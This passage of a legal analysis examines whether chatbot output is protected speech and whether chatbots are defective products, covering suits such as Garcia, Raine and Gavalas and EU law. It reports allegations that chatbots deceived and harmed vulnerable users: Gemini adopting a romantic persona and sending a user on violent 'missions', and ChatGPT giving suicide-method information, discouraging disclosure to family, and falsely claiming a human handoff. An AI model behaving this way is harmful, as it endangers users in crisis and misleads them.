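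Goldman called the order's sentence about words strung together plainly wrong, because that is what speech is, and thought the real question was who the speaker was. Calvert, in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), argued that Barrett's concern was irrelevant because she was discussing a company's editorial choices about other people's posts, whereas *Garcia* concerned users' right to receive newly written words. Calvert relied instead on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are speech because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue, and said interactivity was not new because children had long read stories that let them choose the plot.

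FIRE added that Barrett wrote only for herself and said only that protection "might" differ. It also argued that if a chatbot's words are not speech, they cannot defame anyone, although courts were already hearing defamation suits over them. It said that if the First Amendment did not apply, a government could, for example, ban AI-written criticism of officials or make chatbots omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War.

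The other side can answer some of these arguments. TLPC urged Judge Conway to wait for a factual record of how the system worked before deciding a question no court had faced. Garcia's lawyers could also fairly say that the company had failed to explain its own analogies. The defamation argument is weaker than it looks, because a plaintiff can argue that a false sentence damages a reputation through what readers take it to mean, whether or not the machine that wrote it has First Amendment rights. FIRE's examples are harder to answer, because each involves a state dictating what citizens may read, and any theory that puts all output outside the First Amendment would seem to allow that.

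Yet a court could strike down every law in FIRE's examples and still let Garcia sue. Those laws would suppress a viewpoint for everyone, while her suit sought compensation for what one company's product allegedly did to one child. Whether the First Amendment treats them alike depends less on the word "speech" than on older cases about books, songs and films.

Character Technologies asked permission for an immediate appeal, and FIRE supported the request. FIRE pointed to *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the first appeals court ruling on Section 230. Hundreds of later courts adopted that ruling's broad reading of the statute, and FIRE argued that an early mistake about AI could last as long. No appeals court ruled on the speech question before the parties settled.

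### Rulings in 2026

The most detailed recent ruling on automated output concerns social media feeds. California's SB 976 bars companies from using minors' personal data to rank their feeds without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and Google asked a federal court in San Jose to block this part of the law. Judge Edward Davila (2026) refused on August 5 in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*.

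The companies argued that a personalised feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Each company first removes posts that break its written rules, then ranks the rest by a score that combines predictions of how likely the user is to like, comment on or finish watching each one. Davila thought the removal stage was expressive, because people wrote the rules and the rules reflect moral judgments. He held that the ranking stage was "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests. Showing someone many cat videos, for example, does not mean that anyone at the company has decided cats are good.

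The companies replied that engineers had designed the ranking and chosen its goals. Davila rejected this argument, reasoning that choosing to maximise engagement is not the same as choosing what to say. He also rejected the argument from users' rights, because minors could still search for any video they wanted. The ruling is preliminary, and he noted that further evidence could change the result.

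A chatbot company could distinguish this case fairly easily. Davila likened feeds to "dumb pipes" carrying other people's content, but a chatbot produces its own sentences, usually because a user asked for them. Other parts of his reasoning would hurt the company. If a company's choice of objective for a system does not make the output its message, then training a model to be engaging may not either. A chatbot's refusals under written rules look like the expressive removal stage, while a habit of telling each user what they want to hear looks more like the ranking stage.

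In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes pictures of people undressed. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) describes a September ruling that losing First Amendment rights was no longer "irreparable" harm for a company that had waited almost three months to sue. That reasoning does little to settle whether AI output is speech.

As of July 2026, courts had not definitively said whether chatbot text is protected speech, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*. One case that could provide guidance is the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, in which the widow of a man who was killed has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

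### Songs, films, games and magazines

If a court holds that chatbot output is speech, the company will cite a long line of failed suits against media producers. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a nineteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued over the Ozzy Osbourne songs he had been listening to. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the songs. It also held that the defendants owed him no duty of care, because they could not have foreseen that a listener would respond this way.

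In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), a jury awarded damages to the family of a fourteen-year-old who died after reading an article about a dangerous sexual practice. The article had repeatedly warned readers not to try it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the award because the article did not urge anyone to try the practice.

In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the families of three students killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that the fourteen-year-old killer had used. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal mainly on tort grounds, holding that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the killings, that the killer's deliberate act broke the chain of causation, and that the ideas and images in a game were not "products". The court added that imposing a duty of care would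 raise serious First Amendment problems.

The older case that most resembles *Garcia* is *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), which FIRE cites. After a boy in Florida killed someone, his family blamed the television networks for his alleged addiction to violent programmes, but the federal court rejected the claim. The common fear in these cases is that liability would lead publishers to drop anything that might upset an unstable person. In 1997, a Texas judge rejecting a suit over rap lyrics predicted that liability would leave "only the most bland, least controversial music".

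### Incitement, crime and the instruction manual

Incitement is not protected speech. The test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state can punish advocacy only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action. The speaker must therefore intend to cause lawless action that is close at hand.

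Chatbot plaintiffs will struggle to prove incitement. A model has no intent that the law recognises, and no company wants its users to die. Suicide is not generally a crime in the United States, so "lawless action" describes it poorly, although the judges in *McCollum* and *Herceg* still asked whether there had been incitement. The *Herceg* court noted that the doctrine grew out of concern about crowds, and it left open whether written material could ever incite. A reply urging a distressed person to act immediately would come closer to incitement than any song, but the plaintiff would still have to prove intent.

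The Supreme Court recognised another exception, for speech integral to criminal conduct, in *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949). People commit extortion and solicitation, and agree to fix prices, almost entirely in words, but that doesn't give these acts First Amendment protection.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) went furthest in allowing liability for published material. A publisher sold a manual for contract killers, and a buyer murdered three people in Maryland. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not stop the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting, because detailed instruction meant to help criminals is not the abstract advocacy that *Brandenburg* protects. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to assist criminals and knew some would use the book. The court stressed how unusual that was and said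 that makers of ordinary films and news reports need not worry. The publisher later settled.

No AI company will make that concession. A plaintiff relying on *Rice* would need evidence that the company meant to help wrongdoers, or at least knew that it was helping one. *Rice* is therefore more useful when staff had read the user's messages than when no one at the company had seen them.

### Why a conversation may differ from a book

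In all the media cases, the publisher issued the same work to everyone and knew nothing about the reader who got hurt. A chatbot answers one person, often over months, and that person may have told it their age, diagnosis and plans. This weakens two of the reasons for protecting publishers. It is harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable when the company's system holds the warning signs, even if no employee has read them. It is also harder to argue that liability would chill speech, because a company, unlike a record company, can change how its chatbot answers a user in crisis without withdrawing any idea from other users.

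Courts have sometimes treated live, targeted encouragement differently from a published work. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because words caused it. The *McCollum* court distinguished *Weirum* because the station had urged listeners to act in real time. *Weirum* is one of the plaintiffs' better precedents in the coordinated California cases because it binds the trial judge.

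Criminal cases have reached different results on whether the First Amendment protects private messages that encourage suicide. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her First Amendment defence. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a man who had sought out suicidal people online, Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but kept the ban on assisting it. A personal message to a vulnerable person can therefore be protected in one state but not in another, even when a human wrote it with a purpose.

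Companies can still argue that personalised output is protected speech. *Brown* protected interactive games, and a federal judge in Illinois did the same in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a suit over games that had allegedly addicted a child. The judge wrote that protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful". Users also write crime fiction and discuss grief with chatbots, and a company worried about liability may refuse far more than it needs to if its system can't tell a novelist from a person in danger. The chilling effect of liability on lawful conversation therefore depends partly on how accurate the safeguards are, a factual question that courts never had to consider in the older cases.

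### Is a design claim a claim about words?

Plaintiffs would prefer to avoid the speech question by suing over design. Judge Conway's order left room for this by letting Garcia bring product claims over faults in the app, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. On this view, requiring a company to check ages or add a button for reporting problems regulates its conduct, much like a rule about fire exits in a theatre, because the company can still express any idea it likes.

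Goldman calls the line between design and content "illusory". He argues that you can't explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does, and that an app's design is itself part of its maker's expression. The *Angelilli* judge was also unimpressed by a claim that games could be made less addictive without changing their content, comparing it to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers. Similarly, if a child is hurt after an app fails to check their age, the injury comes from what the characters write.

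Judges disagree about laws that regulate design directly. Arkansas made social media companies liable for any "design, algorithm, or feature" that they know harms users in certain ways. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The judge found that it probably restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Judge Davila refused to block California's rule eight months later. One difference that may matter is that Arkansas defined the forbidden features by their harmful effects on users, which can depend on what the posts contain, while California regulated the use of personal data for ranking, regardless of content.

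A similar test could sort the chatbot claims by whether the proposed fix would leave the replies unchanged. Age checks, parental controls and limits on session length would mostly pass. Goldman objected in May 2025 that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-verification law for pornographic sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. That decision concerned sexual material and may not extend to every chatbot, though it bears on the sexual messages that Garcia alleged. A demand that a character be less affectionate, or stop agreeing with a user's delusions, would fail the test because a company could meet it only by changing the words. For those claims, a plaintiff has to argue that a private, continuing conversation deserves less First Amendment protection than a song.

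## Is a chatbot a product, and what makes its design defective?

Even if neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment bars a design claim, the claim can still fail under ordinary tort law. For strict liability, a plaintiff has to show that the chatbot is a product and that it was defective.

American courts created strict product liability for physical goods. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that the bottler should pay even if nobody could prove carelessness, because a manufacturer can guard against hazards that buyers can't see and can insure against the rest. The full court adopted this view in 1963. *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog commentary on California law, argues that the same reasons apply to apps that a company builds once and distributes to millions of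 strangers.

If a chatbot is a product, the company's terms of service give it little protection, because courts generally refuse to enforce disclaimers of product liability for physical injury. Suppliers of components can also be liable, which is one way Garcia's suit reached Google. In design claims, strict liability helps plaintiffs less than the word "strict" suggests, because one of the two main tests for a defective design weighs risks against costs much as negligence does.

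### Mushrooms and flight charts

The usual definition of a product comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts can choose whether to follow it. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property, but services do not count.

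A chatbot isn't tangible, so a plaintiff has to argue that it is similar enough to tangible products. Courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes, and they have been even more hesitant to call words one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that a book's paper and binding are a product but the ideas in it are not. It worried that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

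Courts had already reached the opposite result for flight charts made by Jeppesen. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a crash near Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach to the airport from above and from the side, in two drawings that seemed to have the same scale, but one covered fifteen miles and the other three. The Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the Second Circuit rejected the argument that supplying charts was a service, because Jeppesen mass-produced them. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld liability even though Jeppesen had accurately drawn a landing procedure that the government had got wrong.

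The *Winter* court explained that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a manual for using one. It added in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

Chatbots have features of both charts and novels. A medical chatbot that returns a wrong dose resembles a faulty chart, because the user is likely to act on the number without weighing it. *Brocklesby* also suggests that the developer could not escape liability by blaming errors in the training documents. But a character that tells a lonely teenager it loves him is closer to a novel. Under *Winter* alone, most of the suicide suits would look like claims about ideas.

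### How the *Garcia* court drew the line

Judge Conway avoided that result by focusing on the app instead of the conversation. The Florida Supreme Court follows an older Restatement that gives only examples of products, such as a car and a chair, so she looked at how other courts had treated apps. A Florida trial judge had ruled in 2022, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit, that the Lyft app was a product because the plaintiff claimed that it distracted drivers, not that it expressed bad ideas. In a suit against the dating app Grindr, a federal magistrate judge had treated the lack of age detection as a design choice.

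Garcia's complaint objected to both design and content, but Judge Conway let only the design objections support the product claims. She acknowledged that the characters' messages may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but reasoned that those exchanges were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) recounts.

That reasoning could let a plaintiff recast almost any complaint about content as one about design, since every harmful message in an app is possible only because someone built the app. It works best when the plaintiff names a feature that the company could have changed and explains how the change would have prevented the harm. Goldman goes further and argues that intangible things are never products, because product liability law covers only movable goods. In July 2025, Judge Conway refused to let the defendants appeal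 immediately.

Defence lawyers Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) describe a wider trend in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, with courts now asking whether a particular feature works like the parts and safety mechanisms of ordinary goods, instead of whether software in general is a product. A plaintiff can therefore get a case started without proving that software in general is a product.

California's courts are more divided. In October 2023, Judge Kuhl dismissed strict liability claims in the coordinated social media cases, so the *K.G.M.* jury decided only negligence. According to SCOCAblog, she held that platforms are services because they are intangible, and compared applying product law to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". In *Neville v. Snap*, where families blamed Snapchat for helping dealers sell drugs to their children, another state judge called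 the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. In the federal social media litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers assessed the platforms' features individually.

None of these rulings binds Judge Schulman in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is more like a personal service than a mass-produced good because each user gets different replies. The best answer is that only the replies differ between users. Millions of people use the same model under the same rules, and no employee exercises judgment over an individual reply.

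### *Gavalas v. Google*

Google has made the strongest known challenge to Judge Conway's approach, in a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man. Gavalas began using Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. His father's complaint alleges that the chatbot's tone changed after Gavalas started using its voice feature. It allegedly adopted a persona he had not asked for, called him its husband, and sent him on violent "missions" to free it. One mission was to Miami's airport, where nobody was hurt. Gavalas died by suicide on October 2.

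His father, Joel Gavalas, sued in federal court in San Jose in March 2026, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times for content about self-harm or violence and that nobody intervened, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). A spokesperson called the conversations a long fantasy role-play and said that Google's models generally handle such exchanges well but are "not perfect" (Enterprise AI World, *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*).

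In May 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the complaint mentions design but is really about Gemini's output, and that courts have refused to apply product liability to such claims because doing so would raise difficult First Amendment questions (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026)). Google also called "dynamic outputs" unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The judge had apparently not ruled by late November.

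Google's argument is strong against allegations about particular messages. It is weaker against the allegation about the flags, because deciding what happens after a warning signal is different from deciding what a chatbot may say. The allegation about the persona falls in between, because the family will call the persona a design choice meant to deepen attachment, while Google can say that it consisted entirely of words. If the judge accepts Google's view, a plaintiff may still have a negligence claim, but Google could raise the same First Amendment argument against that claim.

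### What would an ordinary consumer expect?

If a chatbot is a product, the court must decide whether its design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way.

A chatbot might reliably direct users to a crisis line if they mention suicide early in a conversation, but often fail to do so after several hundred messages. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of weakness in August 2025, writing that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

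The plaintiff would argue that long conversations are a foreseeable use, since the company sells subscriptions to people who talk to its chatbot for hours, and that a user who sees a chatbot respond carefully at first has no reason to expect the care to fade. The company would answer that people know chatbots make mistakes, partly because of an on-screen notice, and that nobody has a settled expectation about a chatbot's six-hundredth reply.

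In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where jurors can judge from ordinary experience what minimum safety to expect. The plaintiff said a wheel had broken free in a crash and crushed the car's floor into her ankles, and the court thought ordinary experience couldn't show how a car should behave in such a collision. Judge Kuhl rejected the test for social media platforms because people use them in such different ways. The Raine family relies on the test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal.

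The test suits some allegations better than the allegation that safeguards fade. In one of the coordinated California cases, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told their suicidal son it was handing the conversation to a human when it was not, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A juror needs no technical knowledge to decide what an ordinary person would expect from that message.

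Which state's law applies also matters. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to require proof of a safer alternative design, which many other states require.

### Was a safer design worth its cost?

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The alternative must be practical and affordable. *Operational Agency* compares this test to a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave for negligence in 1947 (*Operational Agency* (2026)). On Hand's formula, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

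*B* < *P* × *L*

A plaintiff who claims that a chatbot's safeguards weakened during a long conversation would have to name an alternative design. One possibility is a separate program that checks each new message for signs of danger, however long the conversation has lasted. Others are repeating the safety instructions at intervals, limiting session length, and passing some conversations to a person.

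An example with invented numbers shows how the comparison works. Suppose users clearly show signs of being suicidal in 100,000 long conversations a year, and the safeguards fail in 20 per cent of them. The checking program would cut failures to 1 per cent, preventing 19,000 a year. If one failure in 10,000 leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, the program would save about 1.9 lives a year. At $13 million a life, close to the figure US regulators use, those lives are worth about $25 million a year.

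Now suppose the program costs $5 million a year to run and wrongly interrupts 500,000 harmless conversations. If each interruption costs a user $10 in lost value, the total burden is $10 million, and the design without the program is defective. If each costs $50, the total is $30 million, and the design is not defective. The result also depends on the one-in-10,000 figure, whose true value nobody knows.

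That uncertainty makes the burden of proof important. In most states that use this test, the plaintiff must prove that the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If a court treats ChatGPT as a product under California law, missing data would hurt OpenAI more than the families.

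### The evidence on each side

Each side could use most of the same evidence for its own purposes.

| Evidence | For the plaintiff | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test results | Failures rose with conversation length, and staff knew before release | Failures were rare, and the company was reducing them |
| Wrongful refusals | The safer design interrupts few harmless conversations | Novelists, nurses and grieving people would lose useful answers |
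| Lost usefulness | Shorter sessions would cost the company revenue but cost users little | People who use long sessions for work or study would lose them |
| Competitors' products | A rival already had the safeguard, so it was feasible | Rivals had the same weakness, so no better design was available |

The company's internal tests are likely to be the most important evidence because outsiders can't easily recreate them. The company may have changed or withdrawn the model before trial, and testing its replacement would show little about the one the user talked to. Competitors' practices are persuasive but not decisive, since a whole industry can be careless. *Operational Agency* argues that safeguards users can easily get around are an unreasonable design choice if stronger ones were feasible.

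Whether a jury hears about a company's later fix depends on the court. Federal rules bar that evidence as proof of a defect, but a plaintiff can use it to show that a fix was feasible if the company denies that one was. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar rule does not apply to strict liability. The families in the coordinated state cases might be able to show jurors that OpenAI later strengthened its safeguards, while the Gavalas family, in federal court, might not be able to use similar evidence.

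### A product that is safe most of the time

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a design defect normally exists in every copy of a product. A dangerously placed fuel tank, for example, is in the same place in every car of that model. Chatbot users may all share the same language model, but it can give a safe reply to one person and a dangerous reply to another who typed the same words. The design sets how likely each reply is, so a court has to decide how often a chatbot may give dangerous replies before its design is defective.

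The consumer-expectations test gives little help in deciding whether a chatbot's design is defective. People can expect a chatbot to be imperfect and still expect it never to encourage suicide. The answer also depends on whether a juror thinks about single replies or whole conversations. A model that gives one dangerous reply in a thousand sounds fairly safe, but if each reply carries the same independent risk, a user who receives a thousand replies has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one that is dangerous.

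The risk-utility test can handle failure rates, but connecting a rate to one person's death is hard. In the example, the checking program prevents 95 per cent of failures, so it would probably have prevented this user's. If it cut the failure rate only from 20 to 12 per cent, it might still be worth its cost, but it would have had just a 40 per cent chance of helping this user. A plaintiff relying on statistics alone would then lose, because causation must be more likely than not. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects and the court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. A chatbot plaintiff may do better, because a transcript can show how the conversation changed after the safeguard failed.

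The alternative design can also be hard to specify. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, and retraining a model to fix one behaviour may change others. Safeguards outside the model, such as a checking program or a session limit, pose less difficulty because an expert can test them without explaining how the model composes its sentences, so plaintiffs have good reason to build their cases around these safeguards.

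One way around these problems would be to treat a dangerous reply as a manufacturing defect, which is a fault that makes one item depart from its intended design. The maker is liable for such a defect however careful it was. If a company intended its chatbot to offer a crisis line and the chatbot did the opposite, the reply arguably departed from the design. But the company would say that it supplies a model, not individual replies, and that the model is meant to give varied replies. Treating replies as manufacturing defects would also make a company liable for every harmful departure from the design, even if no safer model existed.

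### What should a company warn about?

A product can also be defective because its maker did not warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must show that a warning would have made a difference. Under Florida law, a plaintiff loses if they did not read the warnings the company gave, or already knew the risk.

Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not alleged that she monitored his use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read warnings. Judge Conway found no authority that required her to allege this in her complaint. Goldman asked how a warning would have reached Garcia if only her son used the app.

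Warnings may also fail to reach parents. In November 2026, a North Carolina couple's lawsuit against Google reached federal court in California. They allege that Google carelessly put a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops, and that the chatbot led their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). If Google had warned only the school, the parents might never have seen the warning.

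In the example of fading safeguards, a notice at sign-up that protections may weaken in long conversations could help a parent decide whether to allow the app, but it would probably do little for a distressed user six hundred messages later. Unlike a ladder maker, a chatbot company can warn the user during the conversation, when the danger appears. Under the Restatement, a warning does not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design.

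OpenAI and Google both stress how often their chatbots referred users to crisis lines. Those referrals help the companies on causation, because they suggest that the user had a way to get help. But they are not quite product warnings, because they do not include the risk that the chatbot itself may reinforce a delusion or become less careful as the conversation continues.

### The European Union's answer

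American judges are still debating whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union has largely settled the question by statute. Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, defines products to include software. According to its preamble, this covers AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. According to the preamble, a substantial update or continued learning can make an existing system count as newly placed on the market. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

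The directive's preamble also says, however, that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could therefore argue, much as Google does in *Gavalas*, that a harmful reply is only information. The claimant would answer that the defect is in the software that generated the reply, which the directive expressly covers. The Court of Justice has not yet decided this question.

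Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, and the claimant does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A company remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

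The directive makes these claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, causation or both are likely, the court must presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

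Those rules address the problem of opaque models better than American tests do. In the example, a European claimant could demand the company's results for long conversations and might then need to show only that a defect was likely. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to demand documents once a case survives a motion to dismiss, so the presumptions would be the bigger difference for them.

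The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. It could help someone whose doctor attributes a psychiatric illness to a chatbot, but not someone whose only harm is a ruined reputation. Claimants do not have to prove fault. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a separate AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission, that would have made negligence claims easier, including through a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

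### The AI LEAD Act

The closest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, which reached the Senate on September 29, 2025. It would make developers liable for negligent design, including inadequate training or testing, and for failing to warn adequately, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*. It would also impose strict liability for defective systems. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified or misused the system, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2937*. The bill would give injured people a federal right to sue and let the US Attorney General enforce the law.

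If enacted, the bill would largely settle whether a chatbot is a product. It would override conflicting state laws but let states keep stronger protections, so a family could still rely on a more generous state rule. It would not affect the First Amendment argument.

The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee (Congressional Record, 2025). In mid-2026, the American Institute of Physics's legislative tracker listed no action after the bill's introduction (AIP, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

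## What care does a company owe the person talking to its model?

The negligence claims against OpenAI can continue even if courts decide that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product and reject the strict liability claims. *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in San Francisco in August 2025, includes both kinds of claim.

### The dispute in *Raine*

The *First Amended Complaint* by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, contains seven claims. Two are for negligence, one over ChatGPT's design and one over OpenAI's alleged failure to warn of its dangers. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The family says features of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched in May 2024, made him increasingly dependent on ChatGPT. They point to its memory for personal details, its human mannerisms and its tendency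 to agree with the user, known as sycophancy.

The family also objects to changes in the rules OpenAI gave the model. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end such conversations, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, when he died. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of his intentions.

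OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly sought help from people he trusted and that they ignored him. OpenAI also argues that he misused ChatGPT and broke its terms.

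The case is now one of the coordinated suits before Judge Schulman, who apparently hasn't ruled on the negligence claims. When he approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August 2026, he told the lawyers to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they could not cooperate (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

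### Does OpenAI owe its users a duty?

California starts from a broad rule. Section 1714 of its Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest hurt his hand on a cracked bathroom tap that his host knew about and had not mentioned. The state's Supreme Court held that judges should make exceptions to the general duty only when policy clearly supports them, and it listed what to consider:

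- how foreseeable the harm was, and how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury
- how morally blameworthy the conduct was, and whether a duty would prevent future harm
- the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community
- whether insurance is available and affordable

Judges apply these factors to a whole category of conduct rather than to one defendant's conduct. In *Raine*, the question would be roughly whether companies that offer conversational AI to the public should be exempt from the duty of ordinary care toward users in distress.

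The family has the better argument on foreseeability, since OpenAI had written instructions for exactly these conversations. OpenAI has better arguments on the connection to the injury and the consequences for the community. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using the video-calling app FaceTime hit a family's car and killed their daughter. Apple had patented a way to lock the app while driving but had not used it. A California appeals court found that Apple owed no duty of care, partly because the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. The connection alleged against OpenAI is closer, because the family says the content of the chatbot's replies contributed to the death. The *K.G.M.* verdict against Meta and Google also rested on negligence, so Judge Kuhl had accepted that a platform can owe its users a duty of care.

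The general duty of care applies to people who create a risk, and doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger from a risk they didn't create. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the court held that the *Rowland* factors can limit a duty but cannot create one where the defendant did nothing to cause the danger. OpenAI will therefore want to describe the case as a failure to rescue Adam, by not alerting his parents or ending the conversation, while the family will stress what ChatGPT wrote.

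### Does a companion have a special relationship with its user?

A person who did not create a danger may still have a duty to protect someone from it if the two have a special relationship, as a hospital has with its patient. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a university has such a relationship with its students in the classroom. The court considered whether one party depends on the other and whether the other has control over safety. It also noted that the duty usually covers a limited group of people and that the relationship often benefits the party that owes the duty.

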